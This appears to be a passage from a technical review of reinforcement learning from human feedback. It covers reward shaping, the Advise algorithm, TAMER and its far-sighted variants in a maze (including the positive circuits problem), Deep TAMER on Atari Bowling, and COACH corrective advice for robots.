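Suppose that the state just after action B has a potential of 5 and all other states have 0. With γ = 0.9, taking B brings an immediate bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which encourages the agent to try it. On the next step the agent leaves that state and loses 5, which is 4.5 when discounted back to the moment of choice. The bonus and the loss cancel, so the value of B stays at 7.29.

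*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the theorem's converse, which is that only potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policies for all transition probabilities. For any other bonus, someone could construct a task in which it leads the agent to a suboptimal policy. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but a designer who does not know the dynamics has no guarantee of this.

Raw human reward is not potential-based. A trainer who presses the approval key for each good-looking move on a circular route gives the agent a positive total for every lap, whereas potential-based bonuses for a lap add up to zero when γ is 1. In the A/B choice with the two-step trainer, if reward shaping permanently adds 4 for A and subtracts 4 for B, A is worth 5 and B only 3.29, so the best policy for the new task chooses A, which is wrong in the original task. Reward shaping with a shrinking weight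 avoids this problem because the theorem is about fixed bonuses, and its bonus vanishes. Action biasing avoids it because it doesn't change the reward. Q augmentation does not shrink its weight, but its update corrects the sum of Q and the bonus, so Q can learn to offset the trainer's error. When states and actions are finite, it is equivalent to a form of shaping with a potential for each state and action, under a mild condition on how the agent chooses actions.

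Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential Φ close to the optimal state values V*. If Φ equals V*, the environment reward plus the bonus has an expected value of Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent with discount factor 0 would then act optimally. This is close to what TAMER assumes a trainer provides, since it assumes that the trainer's judgements already account for future consequences.

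In 2010, Knox and Stone tried to build a potential from human reward by taking the highest predicted reward in each state, Φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a). This method had the least influence of all eight. They suspected that trainers' key presses contain information about which action is better in a given state but little about which states are better, which is the only information a potential can use. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states are better.

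Potential-based bonuses are still more popular in theory than in robotics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 case study of a humanoid robot learning to run, found that they hardly sped up learning but were easier to tune than ordinary bonuses.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

In all of these hybrids, someone must decide how many points a key press is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), argued that "right" and "wrong" are statements about the action and should not become rewards. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a trainer who labels an action gives the correct label with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

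C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7, the formula gives 0.70 after one "right" label, 0.84 after two and 0.93 after three. With C = 0.5 it always gives 0.5, so labels from a trainer who is guessing have no effect. Advise also uses a stricter version of the formula, in which only one action per state can be optimal and labels for the other actions also count as evidence.

The agent separately learns from environment reward with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action and can therefore estimate the probability that the action is best. The agent multiplies this probability by the one estimated from the trainer's labels and chooses actions in proportion to the product.

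Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man (a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost) and Frogger. The trainer was a program that used a handmade list of the best action in each state, so the researchers could control how often it gave labels and how often the labels were correct. In the Pac-Man results below, 0 is the score of Bayesian Q-learning alone and 1 is the highest possible total over 300 episodes.

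| Trainer | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correctly | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correctly | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |

The published table swaps the settings for the two middle cases, judging by its column names and the discussion in the text. Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons across both games.

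Advise's advantage with an unreliable trainer is partly built in, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C. They tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer and did not retune them when the trainer got worse, arguing correctly that C would not have told them how to set those methods' parameters. Control sharing, which had done so well in 2012, was much the weakest here, possibly in part because this version stored feedback separately for each state and action instead of fitting a model that generalises. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that counting labels turns them into values after all.

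A programmed trainer with one correct answer per state is also unlike a person. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, therefore collected labels from 26 volunteers, who all judged the same moves in recorded Pac-Man games by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agents then played 1,000 games with these labels and environment reward, and their score was the average performance over those games. For comparison, a programmed trainer judged the same moves using a policy that always won.

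| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Programmed trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the program. But the program had only one winning strategy and marked other winning moves as wrong, while people may have accepted several good strategies. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat each volunteer's 30 learning runs as independent. With a sample size of 26, the interval for people without special instructions would be about ±6 on board 2 and ±22 on board 3, and they would still lead the program on both boards.

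The experiment measures learning speed, not final performance, because every agent eventually learned to play these boards optimally, with or without labels. It also cannot show what happens when a trainer is consistently wrong. The formula treats each label as independent evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. In the A/B choice, the two-step trainer would call B wrong every time. The 2015 agent turned its value estimates into probabilities with a fixed formula, in which a lead of 6.29 points makes B about 66 times as likely as A. If A has no labels, six "wrong" labels for B at C = 0.7 outweigh that lead, so the agent would keep preferring A even if its estimates were exact. In Pac-Man, winning or losing is worth 500 points, so the environment reward easily overrides a handful of bad labels. The 2013 agents had a different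 safeguard because they used Bayesian Q-learning, in which confidence in B keeps growing with experience and can eventually outweigh any fixed number of labels.

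## Grid-world navigation: how far ahead the agent plans on human reward

The TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car were myopic. An agent could instead plan to collect as much predicted human reward as possible over many steps. The trainer would then only need to mark the goal, and the agent could work out the route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knew. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested how far ahead such an agent should plan and found that planning further ahead made it perform worse. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they changed one feature of the task and got a far-sighted agent to work.

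Researchers were already using short-sighted agents without remarking on it. Programmers who write their own reward function rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found factors from 0.7 to 0.9 in five of six earlier projects that used human reward. The sixth used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value.

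### The maze and its trainers

The task was a maze of 30 cells in which a simulated robot frog had to find water. Every 0.8 seconds the robot moved up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall left it where it was. The shortest route took 19 moves.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned each one to an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers first steered the robot to the water themselves three times and practised teaching it. The real session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps (four minutes). Trainers chose how to reward the robot, and those whose robots performed in the top half earned 25% more.

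The agent, VI-TAMER, learned a reward model Ĥ from the key presses as before. It also ran value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly recomputes the value of every cell:

V(s) = max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the cell that move *a* leads to. The agent repeated this calculation for the whole maze about 40 times between moves, so its plan lagged only slightly behind the latest feedback. Knox and Stone gave it the map, so it knew where each move led and did not have to explore to plan. Because it maximised its objective almost perfectly, any bad behaviour came from the objective itself. With γ = 0 the second term disappears and the agent is an ordinary TAMER agent.

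### Results when the water ended the episode

In the 2012 version, reaching the water ended the episode, and the agent counted no reward beyond that point. Agents did worse as the discount factor rose. The reported group sizes and significance tests imply that all 10 agents with γ = 0 reached the water five times, as did 7 of 8 with γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 with γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 with γ = 1. Because the groups are small, chance could easily explain the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7, but not the one between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006).

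Results in Mountain Car were similar. Knox and Stone took the frozen reward models of the nineteen trainers from 2009 and let new agents learn from each model for 4,000 episodes at various discount factors. They cut off any episode after 400 steps, so the worst possible score was −400. The agents ended at that score under all nineteen models with γ = 1 and under eighteen with γ = 0.99. Yet under every model the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Many of the γ = 1 agents drove well early on, but their performance collapsed with further learning. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each was looping through the same states.

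These nineteen trainers had taught myopic agents and may have adapted their feedback to that kind of learner. The maze experiment avoids this problem because each of its trainers taught an agent that used the discount factor being tested.

### Why the agent circles

People who train agents give more positive than negative feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal found this in 16 of their 18 trainers during the first quarter of training, when the agent is usually at its worst. Of 46 trainers in Knox and Stone's own Tetris and Mountain Car studies, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative.

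For an agent that plans ahead, this generosity makes finishing expensive. If it can find a loop that earns +1 at every step, then with γ = 0.9 the loop is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

while stepping into the water for +1 is worth 1, because the episode ends there. The agent stays in the loop. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. With γ = 1 the loop is worth infinitely much, and no reward at the goal can compete with it.

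The trainer does not have to approve of the loop itself. Suppose that a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the water, including the last, and a punishment of *p* for each step away from it. An agent one cell from the water can step in and earn 1. It can also step back, step forward again, and repeat this for ever, which is worth

(γ − p) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9 and no punishment for stepping back, this comes to 4.74. The agent follows the route correctly for eighteen moves and then paces back and forth in front of the water. Pacing stops being worthwhile only when *p* exceeds a threshold that depends on the discount factor.

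| Discount factor | Punishment needed if the water earns +1 | Punishment needed if the water earns +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A trainer who repeatedly presses the approval key when the robot reaches the goal can still get an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 to learn the task, but not one with γ = 0.99. For an agent with γ = 1 to learn it, the trainer must punish every step back as much as they rewarded the step forward, everywhere in the maze.

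Most trainers did not meet such a standard. After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 learned reward models for loops with positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of them. Half of the trainers who had given mostly negative reward had still created one. The seven models without such loops came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 times as much positive reward as negative.

Some trainers adapted their feedback to the agent. All trainers of myopic agents gave mostly positive reward, whereas most trainers of agents with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that reached it.

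Research on how people teach suggests a reason for the mismatch. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* used two experiments with a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect the learner to collect as much reward as possible or to read each reward as a comment on the action it just took. People's feedback fitted the second hypothesis better, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues state the same conclusion in the title of *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. If it is right, a trainer who approves of the same good step twice is only repeating a comment, but an agent that adds up its rewards counts the repetition as extra reward.

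### What a myopic agent gives up

A myopic agent considers only the immediate reward, so it avoids the trap. One cell from the water, it compares +1 for stepping in with 0 or −*p* for stepping back, and it steps in. It does this no matter how much positive reward the trainer gives, as long as the trainer rewards the right move more than the others.

The trainer of a myopic agent has to judge every part of the task. If a trainer gives +1 when the robot reaches the water and nothing anywhere else, an agent with γ = 0.9 that knows the map can work out the whole route from that one signal. The last move is worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first move of the nineteen-move route 0.9¹⁸ = 0.15, so in every cell the move towards the water has the highest value. A myopic agent learns from the same signal only what to do in the last cell and perhaps its neighbours. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013),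 in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, describe the trainer of a myopic agent as having to micromanage it.

The myopic agent also has no way to repair a plan. If someone blocks the route, it will keep making the approved moves.

### When reaching the water starts a new trip

In their 2013 experiment, Knox and Stone made the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, the agent experienced a return to the start, and it treated rewards from the next trip as consequences of its current behaviour. The trainer saw the same maze as before.

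This removes the penalty for finishing. Suppose the trainer again gives +1 for every step towards the water, and γ = 0.9. An agent that walks the route, reaches the water and starts over earns +1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 10. Pacing in front of the water is still worth at most 4.74, so the agent enters the water.

The change also makes uniform generosity harmless. If a trainer adds the same amount *c* to every reward in a continuing task, the value of every policy rises by c / (1 − γ), so their ranking does not change. In a task that ends, the extra *c* favours the policy that delays the end longest. In either version, a trainer who is too generous in the wrong places can still mislead the agent, for instance by rewarding a detour more than the direct route.

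After Knox and Stone removed incomplete and careless sessions, each group had between 20 and 23 trainers. Except at γ = 1, which is a poor choice for a task without an end, the discount factor no longer made a significant difference to success. Agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

| Discount factor | Reached the water five times | Of these, found the water after the route was blocked |
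|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 19 of 23 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 12 of 23 | 1 of 12 |

Five arrivals in 300 steps is a lenient criterion, since it allows 60 moves per trip, about three times the shortest route. An agent that meets it has learned to reach the goal, but not necessarily by a good route.

Knox and Stone then tested what the successful agents had learned besides the route. They first started each agent from ten cells off the shortest path. Agents with higher discount factors reached the water within 100 steps more often, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 did so from all ten cells. Some agents may have visited these cells more than others during training, so the discount factor may not be the only cause.

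For the harder test in the table's last column, Knox and Stone put an obstacle two cells before the water, forcing the robot to take another route, and set the predicted reward for the two moves into the blocked cell to 0. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 reached the water. A gap like the one between 9 of 19 and 1 of 14 would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

Ten of the nineteen agents with γ = 0.99 also failed. Knox and Stone do not explain why, but a likely reason is how people rewarded the robot. Some trainers described approving of each step that matched the route they had in mind. Such rewards teach even an agent that plans far ahead to follow the route rather than to reach the destination. Once the obstacle appears, the old steps are still worth +1 each, and walking up and down the blocked corridor can earn more reward than a detour that nobody has rewarded.

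### Larger tasks and a second way to end

A maze of 30 cells is small enough for an agent to recompute the value of every cell many times between moves. In most tasks this is impossible, and agents update mainly the states they can soon reach. Knox and Stone built such an agent, which simulated paths of 40 steps from its current cell, and had new trainers teach it in the continuing maze with γ = 0.99. This agent took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the agent that recomputed the whole maze.

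They suspect that the trainers' generosity was again responsible. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and positive reward raises the values of the cells the agent has already visited, so familiar cells look better than unknown ones and the agent keeps going back. The trainer cannot reward moves near the water because the agent never gets there. Whether the task was continuing made no clear difference to this agent's overall performance.

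Knox and Stone rejected the idea of avoiding this problem by treating all human reward as negative, because it assumes that every ending is a good one. An agent that receives negative reward at every step will look for the quickest way to end the episode, which in the first maze was to reach the water. They also added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water, so that such an agent would jump into it.

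In the maze with the pit, the agent that recomputed everything did best when the task was continuing. But when either the pit or the water ended the episode, it was significantly less likely to reach the water ten times than the agent with the limited planner. Poor planning can protect an agent from a wrong objective, and Knox and Stone attribute this result to the weaker planner being less likely to find the loops.

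Results for Mountain Car were less encouraging. Knox and Stone made the task continuing and reused the nineteen frozen models. The agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99, but they still performed poorly above 0.9. The best factor was 0.7, where agents reached the top 8.4 steps sooner than myopic ones, though that difference may be due to chance.

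### Whether planning raised the ceiling

In the introduction to their 2013 paper, Knox and Stone wrote that learning about the goal leads an agent to "policies that surpass those known to the trainer". In a later article they wrote only that it has the potential to do so, which fits the evidence better. Every trainer had steered the robot to the water before teaching it, and an agent can hardly improve on a person's knowledge of a 19-move route. In the blocked maze, nine agents found their way through cells where the old route was no use. They went beyond the feedback they had received, but presumably not beyond what their trainers could have found.

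Whether planning could do more depends on what the rewards measure. Take the trainer from the example of actions A and B, who sees two steps ahead and so gives A +1 and B −1. Once B is behind the agent, its payoff of 10 comes within the trainer's view, and the trainer approves of each of the three moves that lead to it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that plans over these labels values A at 1 and B at

−1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.44

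The agent picks B against the trainer's judgement of that choice and gets the better result. Planning combines several of the trainer's short-sighted judgements into a longer-term one. This requires the agent to have visited the states after B while the trainer was watching, and a planner that prefers familiar states may never go there.

Suppose that the payoff of B is 1 instead of 10. Discounted over three steps, it is worth only 0.73, so A is the better choice. If the trainer still gives +1 for each correct move after B, the agent again computes a value of 1.44 for B and wrongly picks it, where a myopic agent would have taken A. Planning on human reward is reliable only if the trainer's approval grows with the size of the payoff, and a trainer who presses a key to mean "correct" has no reason to scale it that way.

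Knox and Stone recommended far-sighted agents for research, but myopic agents for practical use until someone solved the problem of planning in large tasks. Knox and colleagues reported in 2013 that TAMER still did better on many complex tasks than the best agents that valued later human reward.

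## Atari Bowling and continuous control: agents that outscored their trainers

The agents in Tetris, Mountain Car and the maze worked from a short description of the task that a person had prepared, such as column heights or a cell number. A video game provides only an image made of thousands of pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) kept the myopic agent but replaced its weighted sum of features with a deep neural network, a function with many layers of adjustable weights that can work directly from images. They also measured how well each trainer played, which the Tetris experiment had not done.

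### Learning from the screen

The experiment used Bowling, a game for the Atari 2600 console. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve up or down once as it rolls. The agent chooses between up, down, bowl and doing nothing about 20 times a second. Scoring follows ten-pin bowling, except that a strike in the last turn earns no extra balls, so a perfect game is worth 270 instead of 300.

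The agent's state is the two most recent screens, which come to 51,200 numbers. Learning to interpret them from scratch would take far more key presses than a person can supply, so Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network, called the encoder, without human feedback. A program played the game at random, and the encoder learned to compress each pair of screens into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild the picture. They then froze the encoder and put a small network on top of it to predict human reward for each action. This left only about 2,000 weights for the trainer's feedback to set, compared with 76,035 in the encoder.

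The agent also reuses its feedback, whereas the original TAMER agent learned from each action once. It stores each key press together with the actions the trainer may have meant, in what Warnell and colleagues call a feedback replay buffer. It updates the network after every new key press, and also every ten time steps using a random sample from the buffer. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, so the agent made about fourteen updates per 100 steps, only four of them from new feedback.

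The third change concerns which actions a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone had assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Warnell and colleagues used 0.2 to 4 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely, so one key press applies to about 76 time steps. For each of these steps the network reduces the error

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where *h* is the human reward and *w* is the probability that the trainer meant that step. TAMER had only required the weighted sum of the predictions to match *h*. Deep TAMER pulls each prediction towards *h* separately, on the view that a trainer who approves is approving of individual actions.

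The long window matters because the trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell. Their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or the spin that decided the result. Warnell and colleagues also tried a delay distribution suggested by Knox and Stone that peaks at about a quarter of a second. It gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the uniform window gives them 53%. Agents taught by eight trainers with Knox and Stone's distribution did worse than those taught with the uniform window.

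### Fifteen minutes of training

Nine people took part. Each first played two full games, both to learn the game and to measure their own skill. They then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. After that, the experimenter reset the agent and the participants trained it for fifteen minutes. A session produced on the order of 1,000 feedback signals.

The agents' average score passed their trainers' average after 7 minutes. After 15 minutes it passed the score of a professional game tester, which came from earlier research on Atari games. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their own trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs.

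Warnell and colleagues also had nine people train agents with the original TAMER, which applied a weighted sum to the same images. These agents did not learn to play in fifteen minutes. Neither did two agents that learned only from the game score, Double DQN, which uses a deep network to estimate action values, and A3C, which learns from sixteen copies of the game at once. Deep TAMER also did better than the previous best method on this game, which trained a network partly on recorded human play. Warnell and colleagues saw this as an advantage of feedback over demonstrations for tasks that are hard to perform but easy to criticise.

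### What the Bowling scores establish

The trainers' baseline is weak because each person played only two games, while still getting to know the task. Some might have improved a good deal with fifteen minutes of practice, the same time they spent teaching. Two games are also too few to measure any one player's skill well. If agents and trainers were equally good, at least six of nine agents would still outscore their trainers about a quarter of the time. The comparison of averages is firmer, since it rests on eighteen human games, and outscoring the professional tester is harder to explain by inexperience. But the individual learning curves were also noisy, so an agent's standing depended partly on when the session stopped.

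People gave TAMER and Deep TAMER the same kind of feedback, so TAMER's failure must come from the learner. The comparison does not isolate which part of the learner mattered, because Deep TAMER differs from TAMER in the network, the pretrained encoder, the buffer and the error it minimises. Warnell and colleagues attribute the failure to the weighted sum, which is plausible for raw images. They varied no setting except the delay window and tested no other game. A much larger study, *CREW* (2024), later had 50 people train agents on three games, including Bowling.

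In fifteen minutes at 20 steps a second, a trainer watches 18,000 steps. Agents trained only on the environment's reward, such as A3C, had needed tens of millions of steps to play other Atari games well, and even with that much training they scored only between 35 and 70 out of 270 on Bowling. Warnell and colleagues suggest that they scored poorly because the game's reward is sparse.

The 2017 claim that the best environment-only agents fail at Bowling is out of date. In 2020, DeepMind announced Agent57, which learns from the game score and was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Bowling. It needed tens of billions of frames. Even ten billion take more than five years to play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second, so human trainers still have the advantage in speed.

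It is also unclear how much the trainers contributed beyond the score. A trainer who presses a key after the pins fall is passing on a simplified form of the environment reward, and the four-second window connects it to the throw. Warnell and colleagues did not run a control that removed the trainer and rewarded the agent with the number of fallen pins, spread over the same window. If that agent learned as quickly, the window and the encoder would explain the speed. The trainers probably did add something, because they pressed a key every 1.25 seconds, while results took 2 to 4 seconds to appear. They must have either pressed several times for one result or judged other things as well, such as where the figure stood before the throw.

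### Corrections instead of approval

In 2015, Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH), a method for training robots and other machines whose actions are amounts, such as a force or a steering angle. After an action, the trainer says only "more" or "less", and the agent changes what it will do the next time it is in a similar state. If the trainer could only disapprove of a force of 3, the agent would have to find out whether 2 or 4 was better. The agent gets no environment reward, so it is a human-only agent, although it learns from corrections instead of human reward.

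Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, describe how the agent decides on the size of each change. The designer fixes a basic step *e*. The agent also learns a function H(s) that predicts the trainer's next correction, from −1 for "less" to +1 for "more". When a correction *h* arrives, the action changes by

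h × e × (|H(s)| + 0.05)

The steps grow when a trainer keeps saying "more", which drives H towards 1, and shrink when the trainer fine-tunes by alternating between "more" and "less", which keeps H near 0. The constant 0.05 prevents the steps from shrinking to zero.

If a state is described by a single feature with value 1, and H moves 30% of the way towards each new correction, the first "more" brings H to 0.3 and raises the action by 0.35*e*. The second raises it by 0.56*e* and the third by 0.71*e*. If the trainer then alternates between "less" and "more", the size of each change settles at about 0.23*e*. The agent thus roughly estimates the size of the error from a series of signals that give only its direction. As in TAMER, it spreads each correction over several recent time steps.

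The action stops changing when the trainer stops correcting it or starts correcting it back and forth around one value. The final value reflects the trainer's judgement rather than their skill at the controls.

### The same people at the controls

*A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018), a doctoral thesis on COACH, reports that the method's agents outperformed users who were learning to control the same systems by remote operation.

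Three of the tasks were about balance. One was a simulated cart with a pole on it, much like Knox and Stone's Cart Pole task. Another was a real pendulum, a weight on a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth before it can hold it upright. The third was an inverted wedge that has to stay level. Participants had several attempts at each task, and the researchers compared their best one with the performance of agents trained by corrections. Nobody kept the pole or the wedge balanced for more than a few seconds, and nobody balanced the pendulum at all. The agents balanced all three.

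Counting a person's best attempt favours the person, so this method doesn't explain why the agents scored higher. But the groups were small, with five trainers in the cart and pendulum experiments, and a few attempts are weak evidence of how well someone could do after a week of practice.

People fail at the controls largely because they react too slowly. The pendulum's controller sets a new voltage 50 times a second. If a person takes at least 0.2 seconds to react, as the TAMER delay model assumes, at least ten steps pass before they respond, and the pendulum has already moved. A correction that arrives just as late can still be useful, because the agent stores it for the next time the pendulum passes through that state. The trainer also doesn't need to know the right voltage. Trainers pressed arrow keys to show which way the pendulum should have moved, and a model of the mechanics translated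 this into more or less voltage.

Agents also learned faster from corrections than from environment reward. On the cart, policy search took five times as long as agents that received advice. On the pendulum, it needed seven times as many episodes to match what the trainers had achieved after 20 episodes. With enough episodes, though, it outperformed the agents trained only by corrections.

### Corrections for deep networks

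In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) added a deep network and a buffer of past corrections to COACH. After about five minutes of practice, ten people trained agents to balance a pole and to drive a simulated racing car from the picture on the screen. Their agents learned much faster than DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions that learns only from the environment's reward, but more slowly than agents corrected by a program that made no mistakes.

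For the racing game, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues compared one agent, which an experienced trainer had taught for about 75 minutes, with published results.

| Agent | Average score over 100 random tracks |
|---|---|
| DQN | 343 |
| A3C, continuous actions | 591 |
| A3C, discrete actions | 652 |
| An unpublished algorithm | 838 |
| World Models | 906 |
| Corrections, experienced trainer | 903 |

The game's designers count it as solved at 900. The agent's score of 903 is an average of 20 evaluations ranging from 895 to 909, so some fell below 900. The agent, trained only on human feedback, took little more than an hour to match the best environment-only agent in the table. But the figure comes from a single, practised trainer, and Pérez-Dattari and colleagues did not record how well that person drives. The result therefore supports a claim about learning speed and final score, but it is not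 evidence that the agent outscored its trainer.

In tests with a programmed trainer, agents that replayed old corrections from a buffer learned more when 20% of the corrections were wrong than agents without a buffer learned from perfect ones. But replay can also undo later corrections, because the buffer stores each correction as a target, which is the action taken plus a step. Suppose the car accelerates at 0.2, the trainer says "more", and the buffer stores a target of 0.5. Later corrections bring the car to 0.8, which is right for that stretch of road. Whenever the agent replays the old target, it moves back towards 0.5, although the trainer only meant that 0.2 was too little. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises COACH methods for assuming that a corrected action is the best one, and notes that this often forces designers to keep only recent feedback. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues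 kept the last 200 corrections for the pole and the last 1,000 for the car.

Deep TAMER keeps all the feedback it receives, which is safe only if a trainer's judgment of an action stays the same. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by MacGlashan and colleagues that assumes this judgment changes. The method is also called COACH, here short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats approval as a measure of how much better an action is than what the agent normally does, so praise for the same action fades as the agent improves. If trainers do behave this way, the old praise in Deep TAMER's buffer overstates the value of actions that were good only for a beginner.

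### Adding a score to the corrections

The 2018 thesis also combined corrections with policy search, in two ways. In the sequential hybrid, the trainer corrects the agent until they can no longer improve it, and policy search then refines the result using the task's score. In the simultaneous hybrid, the trainer's corrections take the place of random variation. The agent keeps the weights that each attempt produced, and after ten attempts it averages them, with a weight for each attempt of

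e^(−R/λ) / (sum of e^(−R/λ) over all ten)

where R is the cost of the attempt, rescaled so that the best has 0 and the worst has 1, and λ sets how strict the selection is. With λ = 0.2, the worst attempt counts for less than 1% as much as the best. A correction that made things worse therefore has little effect on the next round.

A test on the cart and pole used a program as the trainer, so its judgement was known exactly. The program compared the agent's action with that of a policy trained earlier and answered "more" or "less" accordingly. Agents that learned from these corrections alone improved fastest at first but finished below both hybrids, which also learned from environment reward. The simultaneous hybrid finished above the program's reference policy, both when all corrections were right and when 20% were wrong. In this test, agents needed environment reward to outperform the trainer's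 standard.

With human trainers, the hybrids again did best in the end. When a small robot arm learned to move its tip to requested positions, the hybrids' average error was 7 millimetres, 40% lower than with corrections alone. The researchers suggest that trainers had trouble seeing depth, which limited the accuracy they could teach.

Celemin, Maeda and colleagues extended the method to whole movements, starting with handwriting. Five people wrote six letters with a pen in front of a camera, and a simulated arm learned each letter from five such demonstrations. The same people then either corrected the arm with four arrow keys during five attempts or wrote the letter five more times. Corrections reduced the distance from the reference letter by an average of 80%, and extra demonstrations by about 40%. On a real arm, with a different group, the reductions were 84% and 31%. People got the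 machine to draw more accurate letters than they could draw by hand. They could see the reference while making corrections, so they only had to notice which side of the line the arm was on.

A second task required a simulated arm to finish a movement in half a second and pass through a given point after exactly 0.3 seconds. Celemin and colleagues ran policy search with and without human corrections for 500 attempts each, on arms with different numbers of joints.

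| Joints | Attempts to cut the cost by 95%, with corrections | Attempts to cut the cost by 95%, policy search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | about 210 |
| 10 | 30 | about 11 times as many |
| 50 | about 25 | not reached (87% after 500) |

Trainers gave about two corrections per attempt at the start and fewer later. The hybrid's advantage grows with the number of joints because policy search has more to explore, while the trainer still only has to say where the tip of the arm should go. With two joints, the hybrid learned faster at first, but policy search alone overtook it after 280 attempts and finished with a cost reduction of 99.2%, against the hybrid's 97.9%. Celemin and colleagues explain that a two-joint arm often cannot move its tip as the trainer asked without changing its whole posture, so some corrections did harm.

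### Why the ball-in-a-cup robot stopped improving

The last task was a children's game in which the player tosses up a ball hanging on a string below a cup and tries to catch it. Two people, one of them a member of the research team, trained a real robot arm that started from a demonstration. The arm caught the ball after about 10 attempts with corrections alone, 15 with the hybrid and about 60 with policy search alone. Each attempt was also judged by how far the ball was from the centre of the cup when it came down. With corrections alone, this distance soon stopped shrinking because the trainers made less effort to improve the arm's performance once they saw a successful catch. Policy search caught up with corrections alone after 75 to 80 attempts. The hybrid kept improving until about the 70th attempt and reached the best average.

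Celemin and colleagues then swapped the cup, which was about twice as wide as the ball, for one only 1.3 times as wide, and kept the same cost function. Although the task was harder, the agents trained by corrections alone improved faster than before. Their trainers kept correcting for about five more attempts, and the final performance was similar to that of the hybrid. People could not see whether the ball fell through the centre of the large cup, but a ball that missed the centre of the small one hit the rim, so they knew which way to correct.

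The earlier levelling-off was therefore not the limit of what this kind of feedback could achieve. The trainers were as able to correct mistakes as before, but the mistakes had become easier to see. The experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing mistakes more clearly from the effect of being more motivated, since a ball that bounces off the rim also gives a trainer a reason to continue. The sample was also small, with only two trainers.

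### Skill in execution or foresight

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Bowling experiment that an agent's performance is "not capped by the trainers' expertise". This holds for expertise in playing, since the agents outscored their trainers, but nobody measured the trainers' judgement.

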